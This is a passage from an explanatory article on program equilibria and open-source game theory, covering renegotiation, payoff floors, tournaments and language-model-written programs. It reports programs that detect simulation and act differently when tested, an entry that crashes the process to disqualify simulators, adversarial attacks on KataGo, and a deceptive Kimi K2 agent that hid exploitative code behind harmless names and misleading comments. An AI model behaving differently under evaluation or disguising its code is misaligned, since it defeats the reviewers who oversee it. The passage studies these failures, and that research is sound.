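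A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* objects that whoever commits first keeps the advantage. A proposer can reply that it locked in an offer of 2 before it heard about the responder's probabilities. The responder must then either take the 2 or follow a policy that can no longer influence this proposer. In a program game, the responder's designer has already made that choice. The rule also doesn't prevent greed, since a responder could publish probabilities that push the proposer to keep only 2.

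So the rule depends on an independent standard of fairness. Yudkowsky deliberately leaves the standard open and asks only what a player should do once they have one. The players' payoffs aren't in common units, so an equal split of points has no special status. One commenter proposes the outcome that maximizes the product of the two players' gains over their Nash payoffs, because rescaling either player's payoffs doesn't change which outcome that is. In the four-round example, that outcome is (12, 12). *Cooperative Oracles*, a forum post that formalizes and generalizes Yudkowsky's idea, gives each player a "fair set" of the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited.

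### Renegotiating after a clash

If two programs both stand firm, or their defaults don't match, both designers can end up with nothing. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies programs that detect such a clash and try to repair it. In the paper's example, two AI assistants each choose a time slot for a meeting between their users, players 1 and 2. If the assistants choose different slots, the users don't meet and both get 0. Slot 1 is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each player.

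Each designer might expect the other to submit a program that insists on its own favourite slot but gives in to an opponent that always insists on its own. The best reply to such a program is to always insist. If both designers reason this way, player 1's program chooses slot 1, player 2's chooses slot 2, and they don't meet. Each designer has maximized their expected payoff given a mistaken belief about the other's program.

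A renegotiation program adds a second stage to a default program:

```
if the opponent is also a renegotiation program:
    work out what the two default programs would play against each other
    if both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome:
        play my part of the improvement
    else:
        play my part of the default outcome
else:
    run my default program against the opponent
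```

Here the assistants could both propose slot 3 whenever their defaults clash. An improvement never makes either player worse off than the default outcome, so the method is a "safe Pareto improvement", an idea that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced. For example, two states that would otherwise fight over a territory could instruct their delegates to hold a lottery where each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

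DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that willingness to renegotiate doesn't weaken a tough default. Specifically, each designer is certain that an opponent which doesn't reach a renegotiated deal will treat a renegotiation program exactly as it would treat that program's default. Adding the renegotiation stage then never lowers a designer's expected payoff. They also assume that designers who expect the same payoff either way choose to renegotiate. The first assumption fails if some opponents give in to a program that always insists but hold out against the same program once it can renegotiate.

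### How much renegotiation guarantees

The programs still have to agree on an improvement, which could bring back the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of outcomes it would accept instead of a single one. If the sets overlap, a common rule selects an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. If they don't overlap, the default outcome stands. The players have to use the same selection rule, but they have no reason to fight over which one, since they can reach the same outcomes under any rule by changing their sets.

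Each program can choose its set after reading how the opponent chooses. If it couldn't, naming more outcomes could leave its player worse off. Suppose that without slot 3 in its set, player 1 would reach a deal worth 2 to player 1 and 0.5 to player 2. If player 1's set always includes slot 3, the selection rule might pick slot 3 and give player 1 only 1. By reading the opponent's code, player 1's program can include slot 3 only when player 1 would otherwise get less than 1.

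An outcome is efficient if neither player can gain without the other losing. DiGiovanni and colleagues' main result is that each designer is willing to renegotiate at least far enough to secure each player the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. Each player's lowest payoff among these is 1, so both get at least 1.

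Besides the assumption about defaults, this result requires that when a program adds certain outcomes to its set, the opponent responds, if at all, only by accepting some of the same outcomes. The added outcomes never make the program worse off. They raise the opponent's payoff to its lowest efficient payoff if it was below that, and otherwise leave it unchanged. The selection rule must also never leave a player worse off when the programs add outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the one it would have selected.

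The scheduling game shows why the guarantee goes no higher. Player 1 hopes player 2 will accept slot 1, which is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2. Offering slot 3 as well is safe, because player 2 would also get 1 there and so would gain nothing by refusing slot 1. If player 1 also offered an even lottery between slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each, player 2 would have a reason to refuse slot 1 and wait for the lottery, and player 1 could lose the chance to get 3.

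More rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily help. If each designer expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round, each concedes as little as possible in every earlier round. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the players can improve on the previous outcome in each round and still finish only slightly above the guaranteed payoffs, however many rounds there are.

How useful the guarantee is depends on the game. This table applies it to four clashes, assuming that the programs can use lotteries over joint outcomes:

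| Clash between the default programs | Payoffs without renegotiation | Payoffs that renegotiation guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling: each insists on its own slot | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Chicken: both dare | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with wreck: DefectBot against the extorter | −2, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Dividing ten dollars: both demand 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the last game, giving all ten dollars to one player is efficient. The other player's lowest efficient payoff is therefore 0, so renegotiation guarantees that player nothing. The designer still needs something like Yudkowsky's rule in that game.

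None of these payoffs is a security floor, because against an opponent that doesn't renegotiate, the program runs its default and can do as badly as the default. In Chicken, suppose a program with the half-and-half default meets an opponent that always dares but will renegotiate. If both programs offer only the safe additions, the first gets 1 instead of 0.5, and the opponent still gets 2. The no-profit guarantee still holds, because the opponent hasn't gained from pushing the program below its Nash payoff of 2.

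The extorter's case is less clear. With renegotiation, a designer who submits DefectBot gets at least 0, the same payoff as giving in, and so no longer has a reason to give in. But if the renegotiated outcome is exactly (0, 0), the extorter loses only 1 point when a threat fails, instead of 3. The threat is then worth making if the extorter believes that more than a fifth of designers will give in anyway, compared with more than three sevenths without renegotiation.

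## Checking a claimed floor: assumptions that fail and how programs have fared

Proofs of a payoff floor or a no-profit guarantee assume that the program can toss coins in private, what it learns about the opponent holds in the real match, it finishes in time, it faces a single opponent, the code it reads is the code that runs, and the payoffs in the matrix are the true ones. If any of these assumptions is false, the proof doesn't cover the program. Even if they all hold, the designer may have miscalculated the equilibrium strategy.

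### Private randomness

A program can safely publish the half-and-half mixture in matching pennies only because the opponent can't see the result of the toss. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* considers agents without private coins, called modal agents, which are deterministic programs like FairBot that choose a move according to what is provable about the opponent. A designer may choose at random which agent to submit, but that agent then makes a definite move that the opposing agent can reason about.

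According to the post's Theorem 1, no matter how one player randomizes among modal agents, the other can choose an agent that wins with probability as close to 1 as they like. Suppose player 1 submits one agent with probability 1/2, a second with probability 1/4, and so on. An opposing agent that beats the first ten wins with probability at least 1,023/1,024. Player 1 then gets at most −0.998 on average, whereas private coins would secure 0. Each player can do this to the other, so the game between modal agents has no equilibrium.

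We can see how one agent can beat ten by working out the agents' moves in numbered stages. A statement counts as provable at a given stage if it was true at every earlier stage, so "X is provable" can change from true to false at a later stage but never back. A modal agent's move depends on finitely many such statements, so it eventually stops changing, and that final move is the one the agent actually plays.

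Suppose a program plays, at each stage, whatever beats the opponent's move at the previous stage. Against each of the ten agents, both sides' moves eventually settle, and the program wins. This program isn't a modal agent, because it never stops updating. But if the designer has it stop at a stage by which all ten matches have settled, it becomes a modal agent that beats all ten.

The remedy is to let programs randomize while they run. A reviewer should check where the random numbers come from, because a seed written into the code makes the program's move deterministic again.

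Private coins also fail if the opponent can learn the result before it moves. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other and learn its actual move. The paper proves that in zero-sum games this benefits only the player who simulates. In matching pennies, an opponent that always simulates always wins, so the floor of the half-and-half mixture falls from 0 to −1.

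### Tests against a stand-in

Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulated program either can't tell that it is in a simulation or can't react to it. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a post from August 2026, shows what happens when a program can tell. Its writer wanted to avoid long chains of simulations by testing whether the opponent is "nice", meaning that it won't try to exploit a program it expects to cooperate. The first attempt, NiceProbeSimulator, runs the opponent against CooperateBot instead of against itself. The post also gives a program that defeats it:

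```
NiceProbeSimulator:
    run the opponent against CooperateBot
    if it cooperates:   cooperate
    else:               defect

AntiNiceProbeSimulator:
    run the opponent with nothing as its input
    if it returns a move:   play that move
    if it crashes:          defect
```

CooperateBot ignores its input, so it cooperates even when that input is empty. AntiNiceProbeSimulator therefore cooperates with it and passes the test. NiceProbeSimulator needs a real program to run, so it crashes on an empty input. In the real match, AntiNiceProbeSimulator therefore defects and gets 5, while NiceProbeSimulator cooperates and gets 0, a leak of 4. Blocking this trick wouldn't help for long, because an opponent that can read code can always distinguish CooperateBot from its actual opponent.

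The second attempt, NiceProbeInspector, edits a copy of the opponent's code. It replaces every call that runs the other player's program with the answer "cooperate", then checks whether the edited code can still defect. The program that exploits it runs the other player's program against DefectBot and makes the same move. The edit replaces that call with "cooperate", so the edited code always cooperates and passes the inspection. In the real match, NiceProbeInspector defects against DefectBot, so the exploiting program defects against NiceProbeInspector.

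The narrowed edit replaces only the opponent's calls that compute how the other program would play against it. But an opponent can hide such a call by first renaming the other program, so the rules would have to forbid renaming. The narrowed edit also fails to recognize NiceProbeInspector itself, because that program never runs its opponent, so two copies defect against each other.

PrudentBot also uses a stand-in, DefectBot, to test how its opponent plays. But PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot itself, so an opponent cannot exploit it by gaming the DefectBot test. A reviewer can apply the same standard to any program. Tests against stand-ins are harmless as extra conditions for leaving the default, but at least one condition must concern the opponent's move against the exact program under review.

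A program can also detect that it is being simulated if the simulation runs slightly differently from the real match. In an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on the prediction market Manifold, where programs could have at most 240 characters, the organizer provided a function for simulating opponents. The function launched them differently from the real matches, and some entries could detect this. One entrant submitted a program that shut down the whole process whenever it detected a simulation, which would have disqualified the program simulating it. The winning program ignored the function and simulated its opponents with its own copy of the code that launched programs in the real matches.

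### Time limits and the cost of checking

A program that searches or simulates needs a time limit, and it has to play its default move when the limit runs out. If it keeps running, its move is whatever the game's rules assign to a program that doesn't finish in time.

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports on a 2013 LessWrong contest in which 21 programs played one round against each of the others, with ten seconds per match. A program that ran out of time was scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent was scored as if the program had defected. Against a defector, running out of time therefore scored 0, compared with 1 for defecting. One entrant, Quinn, submitted a program that waited nine seconds before defecting against almost everyone, so a program that simulated it twice without a timer of its own ran out of time. Quinn explained that the program would get only 1 point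 from such opponents anyway, so the delay would not lower its own score and could take a point from them.

The clock should cover everything that depends on the opponent's code, and a crash should lead to the default too:

```
for at most 8 of the 10 seconds:
    try to establish that the opponent plays τ2 against me
if this succeeded:                          play τ1
otherwise, including after any error:       play σ1*
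```

An opponent's time limit can also matter. *A failed solution* describes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for up to one second, copies the result, and defects if time runs out. NiceProbeInspector correctly classifies BudgetBot as cooperative, so it cooperates. But if it takes longer than a second to do so, BudgetBot defects and NiceProbeInspector gets 0. BudgetBot handles its time limit correctly, but NiceProbeInspector wrongly bases its move on what BudgetBot would do with unlimited time.

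Time limits measured in seconds also make a program's move depend on how busy the computer is. In another LessWrong tournament, in 2014, eleven programs played matches of 100 rounds, and the organizer ran the tournament 1,000 times. In two of those runs, two programs that otherwise cooperated with each other fell into mutual defection about halfway through a match, after one of them defected for no visible reason. A participant suspected irregular processing times, since one of the programs was otherwise deterministic. Limiting the number of computing steps instead avoids this problem. A commenter on *A failed solution* suggests giving each program a fixed number of steps, some of which it can pass on to the programs it simulates.

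Checking can also cost money, as in Kovařík and colleagues' main example. Alice can hire an AI system to manage her savings. If its maker is honest, each side gains $25,000. If the maker cheats, Alice loses $100,000 and the maker gains $150,000. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the system and find out what it will do. In one equilibrium, she pays for the simulation five times in six and otherwise hires without checking, and the maker cheats 7% of the time. On average, Alice gets $16,250 and the maker gets $25,000.

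This equilibrium strategy has a poor floor. If the maker always cheats, it still gets $150,000 one time in six, or $25,000 on average. Alice loses $100,000 one time in six and pays the programmer the other five times, so on average she loses $22,500. The no-profit guarantee holds, but Alice could have secured $0 by not hiring at all. Cheaper checks wouldn't help much. Kovařík and colleagues show that, over a range of simulation costs, changing the cost changes only the strategy of the player being simulated. If the programmer charged $1,000, the maker would cheat 1% of the time in equilibrium, but Alice would still skip the check one time in six, and her floor would be a loss of $17,500.

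### Opponents that act together

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by switching alone, but two or more opponents may be able to gain by switching together. In an example from *Modal Combat*, three pirates each propose a way to divide ten coins, and any division that two of them propose takes effect. If all three propose giving pirate 1 four coins and the others three each, no single pirate can change the result, so this is an equilibrium. But if pirates 2 and 3 both switch to a proposal that gives them five coins each and pirate 1 nothing, they each gain two coins.

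Pirate 1 can't prevent this with a better program, because the other two need only each other's agreement. According to the post, some pair can always do this, whatever strategies the three start from, and reading code or randomizing doesn't change that. Anyone claiming the no-profit guarantee in a game with several opponents should therefore specify whether it covers one deviating opponent or a group.

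Opponents that coordinate can also hold a program to a lower payoff than opponents that act independently. Suppose players 2 and 3 each show heads or tails, and player 1 tries to guess whether they will show two heads, two tails or one of each. A correct guess is worth 1. If the opponents choose independently, they do best when both favor the same side and each shows it two thirds of the time, which holds player 1 to an expected payoff of 4/9. If they share random numbers that player 1 can't see, they can make all three results equally likely and hold player 1 to 1/3.

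Player 1 can secure 1/3 by guessing at random, so 1/3 is the true maximin value. A reviewer who assumes the opponents act independently would overstate this value. The safe method is to calculate v1 as if one player controlled all the opponents.

### Code that doesn't show everything

Duclaux and colleagues also study partial transparency, in which a program receives a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing instead of its opponent's exact source code. They adapt the proof-based program DUPOC to this setting. The adapted program checks which of the possible opponents would provably cooperate with it, adds up their probabilities, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold.

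Unlike DUPOC, this version can be exploited. Suppose its threshold is 90%, and the distribution gives 90% to a program that cooperates and 10% to one that defects. This version then cooperates, so an opponent who has submitted the defecting program gets 5 and leaves it with 0. A threshold of 100% helps only if the distribution always includes the actual opponent. Even then, the proofs cover what each opponent does when it knows exactly which program it faces, which it may not know under partial transparency.

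Duclaux and colleagues also identify a condition under which reading about the opponent is useless. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program they might submit and any information it might receive, they could substitute one that looks the same to the opponent but plays any action they choose. If both players can do this and nobody randomizes, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the base game. This is because an undetectable deviation leaves the opponent's move unchanged, so a player who isn't already playing a best reply can gain by switching to one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium outcome is then mutual defection.

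For example, player 2 may be able to test player 1's program on a set of inputs but not read it. Player 1 can then submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and differently on all others. Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests deter this only if the program can't distinguish them from the real interaction, and they compare the problem to AI systems that recognize when someone is evaluating them.

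A program that always plays σ1\* doesn't use the opponent's code, so it still caps the opponent's payoff when the disclosed code is false. Any exception to this default relies on the disclosure being true. Even CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, gets 0 against an opponent that displays CliqueBot's code but runs DefectBot. For each exception, a reviewer should ask who verifies that the disclosed program is the one that runs.

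### Opponents that want to do harm

The no-profit guarantee assumes that the opponent cares only about its own payoff in the matrix. Suppose instead that an opponent counts each point the program loses as worth w points to itself. In Chicken, an opponent that dares against a default of Dare gives up 1 point and costs the program 4. This is worthwhile if w is greater than 1/4. Against the half-and-half default, daring costs the opponent nothing, so any positive w is enough. In general, the guarantee deters an opponent only if

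```
w < (what the opponent gives up) / (what the program loses)
```

Rankings and elimination rounds can create such motives even when nobody is malicious. In the 2014 tournament, for example, the designer of CheeseBot, one of the two programs that shared first place, wanted to ensure that an opponent could push CheeseBot below 300 points, the score for cooperating in all 100 rounds, only by lowering the opponent's own score. This is the strict no-profit guarantee with mutual cooperation as the reference point.

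A program called TatForTit defected against CheeseBot in round 98, and both defected in the last two rounds. TatForTit won the match 298 to 293. It lost 2 points and CheeseBot lost 7, so the guarantee held in this match. But in 32 of the 1,000 runs, the two met when only three programs were left. In those runs, CheeseBot finished last and was eliminated, and TatForTit won the tournament. CheeseBot tied for first place in the other 968 runs.

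A designer who expects rivals like this should change the matrix to include what they are competing for, then recalculate the default. If only relative scores matter, the game between two players is zero-sum, and an equilibrium strategy of that game protects the player's payoff.

### Measuring the floor

To check the payoff floor of a program that ignores its input, a reviewer only has to try each of the opponent's actions. A program that reads code faces infinitely many possible opponents, but it may respond to only one feature of them. For example, ε-grounded FairBot responds only to the opponent's probability of cooperating.

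When no such shortcut exists, the reviewer has to search for opponents that do damage. The method in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) could serve as a starting point. They give a language model the source code of an opponent's program and ask it to write a program that does well against that opponent. They then run the two programs and have the model revise its code using the payoffs and any errors. They tested this on simple coordination games and on a grid game in which players collect food together, so they were looking for good partners as well as good replies.

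A reviewer would hold the program fixed and run two searches over opponents. The first is for the opponent that leaves the program with the lowest payoff, which gives an estimate of the floor. The second is for the opponent that gets the highest payoff for itself among those that hold the program below u1\*, which gives an estimate of the leak. Both searches are needed because the most harmful opponent is often not the one that profits most.

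Either search can prove that a program is unsafe but not that it is safe. If the worst opponent found holds the program to 0.7, the floor is at most 0.7. Similarly, the true leak is at least as large as the one found. Lin and colleagues note that no general method can verify what arbitrary programs do, a consequence of Rice's theorem. So the guarantee has to come from a proof about the program's structure, and the search can catch mistakes in the proof or the code.

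Searching too narrow a set of opponents can greatly overstate a program's payoff floor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a payoff of −10 for cooperating with a defector, a search limited to deterministic opponents would put the floor of ε-grounded FairBot close to 1 for small ε, when the true floor is about −0.36.

If a program mistakenly cooperates with a defector in 1% of matches, a reviewer who runs 100 matches has about a one in three chance of never seeing the mistake. And if the opponent can choose when the mistake happens, an average over ordinary matches is weak evidence about the worst case.

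### When the equilibrium strategy is wrong

Even if every assumption holds, the designer may have only an approximate equilibrium strategy. If the best reply to that strategy earns the opponent δ more than u2\*, a program that always plays it has a leak of at most δ. In a zero-sum game, the program's floor is v1 − δ. In other games, a small δ doesn't guarantee any particular floor, and neither does playing an exact equilibrium strategy.

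In large games, δ is usually unknown, and a program can play very well against ordinary opponents even when δ is close to its maximum. The best-known case is the Go program KataGo. In work published in 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker isn't a strong Go player. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, and KataGo doesn't detect the danger to the group until it is too late to save it.

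Go is a zero-sum game, so an equilibrium player would win at least half its games if it played each colour equally often. KataGo won less than 3% of its games against the attacker. Its strategy was much further from equilibrium than its results against people and other programs suggested, though the minimax theorem still holds for Go.

In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training KataGo on positions from the attack, alternating between training new attackers and training KataGo against them, and replacing its neural network with one of a different design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, so stopping a known attack does not show that a program can resist others.

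Better calculation, or a new search after each repair, can fix a badly calculated strategy, but neither helps when an assumption has failed. In matching pennies, for example, a perfect equilibrium strategy still loses every game to an opponent that can see the coin.

### Results from program tournaments

Tournaments show how programs do against the opponents that people actually submit, though the results depend heavily on who enters and on luck. In the 2013 contest, the top three programs all ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. The organizer ran each match once. A participant then ran the whole contest another 100 times, and the order changed:

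| Entry | What it did | Points in the contest | Average over 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | cooperated with CooperateBot, otherwise waited and defected | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | defected in every match of the contest | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | random, defecting about 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | random, half and half | 36 | 32.5 |
| rpglover64 | random, half and half | 38 | 32.0 |
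| Three entries identical to CooperateBot | always cooperated | 24, 26 and 28 | 26.1 each |

Through luck alone, the three identical programs differed by up to 4 points in the original contest, more than the gap between first and third place. In the repeats, the entry that behaved like DefectBot came second. A constant Nash default did well in this contest because several entries cooperated even with a program that always defected. One participant thought the designers of the more elaborate programs had prepared for equally elaborate opponents, when most entries were simple, and another largely agreed.

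In the 2014 tournament, DefectBot never survived the first round. With 100 rounds per match, two programs that cooperated throughout got 300 points each, while DefectBot got only 100 from an opponent that always defected in return. The top three programs all checked whether their opponents would punish a defection, cooperated if so, and defected if not. The Manifold winner similarly simulated the opponent's current move and its next two moves if the program defected twice. If the opponent cooperated at first and then punished both defections, the program played tit for tat. Otherwise, it defected.

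These programs did well because they left the default against some opponents, when there was good reason to, and kept defecting against the rest. But the tournaments didn't measure any program's payoff floor, because entrants wrote their programs to score well against the whole field, not to minimize any one program's payoff.

### Programs written by language models

More recently, *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested programs written by language models. All the agents used the model Kimi K2, with one of three instructions. Some had to maximize their score, some had to do so as cooperatively as possible while defending themselves against exploitation, and some could deceive their opponents. Each pair of agents played a match of ten programming rounds. In each round, both agents wrote a new program after seeing the opponent's previous one, and the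 programs then played either ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or a game of collecting coins on a grid. In the coin game, a player gains 1 point for taking any coin and loses 2 when the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. Each pair played ten matches.

All three kinds of agent generally scored highest against a cooperative one. The cooperative agents scored less against the deceptive and the purely score-maximizing agents than against each other, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the exploitation as moderate. Agents with permission to deceive didn't do much better than their opponents. The cooperative agents' programs mostly contained countermeasures against the opponent's last program. The deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency.

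In one coin game, a deceptive agent planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. In the plan, the agent told the programmer to hide this behind harmless function names and to describe the code in comments as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". An opponent that judged the program by its names and comments would have misread it, even though the full code was available.

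Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations of the three kinds of agent, in which kinds with above-average payoffs became more common. In the coin game, the purely score-maximizing agents took over from any starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable.

In one test of how well language models understand such programs, models had to predict whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or revealing class names, and 84% of the time when every name was a meaningless string. Models did worse on strategies that randomize. These results predate the models of 2026, which may well be more accurate.

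Even a perfect score on this test wouldn't justify leaving the default, because the test concerns behaviour towards CooperateBot, the stand-in that AntiNiceProbeSimulator recognizes. Average accuracy can also hide a large loss to a particular opponent. If a program cooperated whenever a model judged its opponent to be cooperative, and the model misjudged defectors 12% of the time, an average defector would get 1.48 and leave the program with 0.88. But an opponent that found one defecting program the model always misjudged would get 5 every time.

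In another experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote pairs of programs meant to cooperate with opponents whose code seemed similar to their own. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, these programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, even though their texts differed and the agents hadn't coordinated. This is much more robust than CliqueBot, which defects if the opponent's code has even an extra space. But the instructions suggested rough tests, such as perhaps cooperating with very short programs, and DefectBot is a very short program. Each program played only against another written to the same instructions, so the experiment didn't test their payoff floor.
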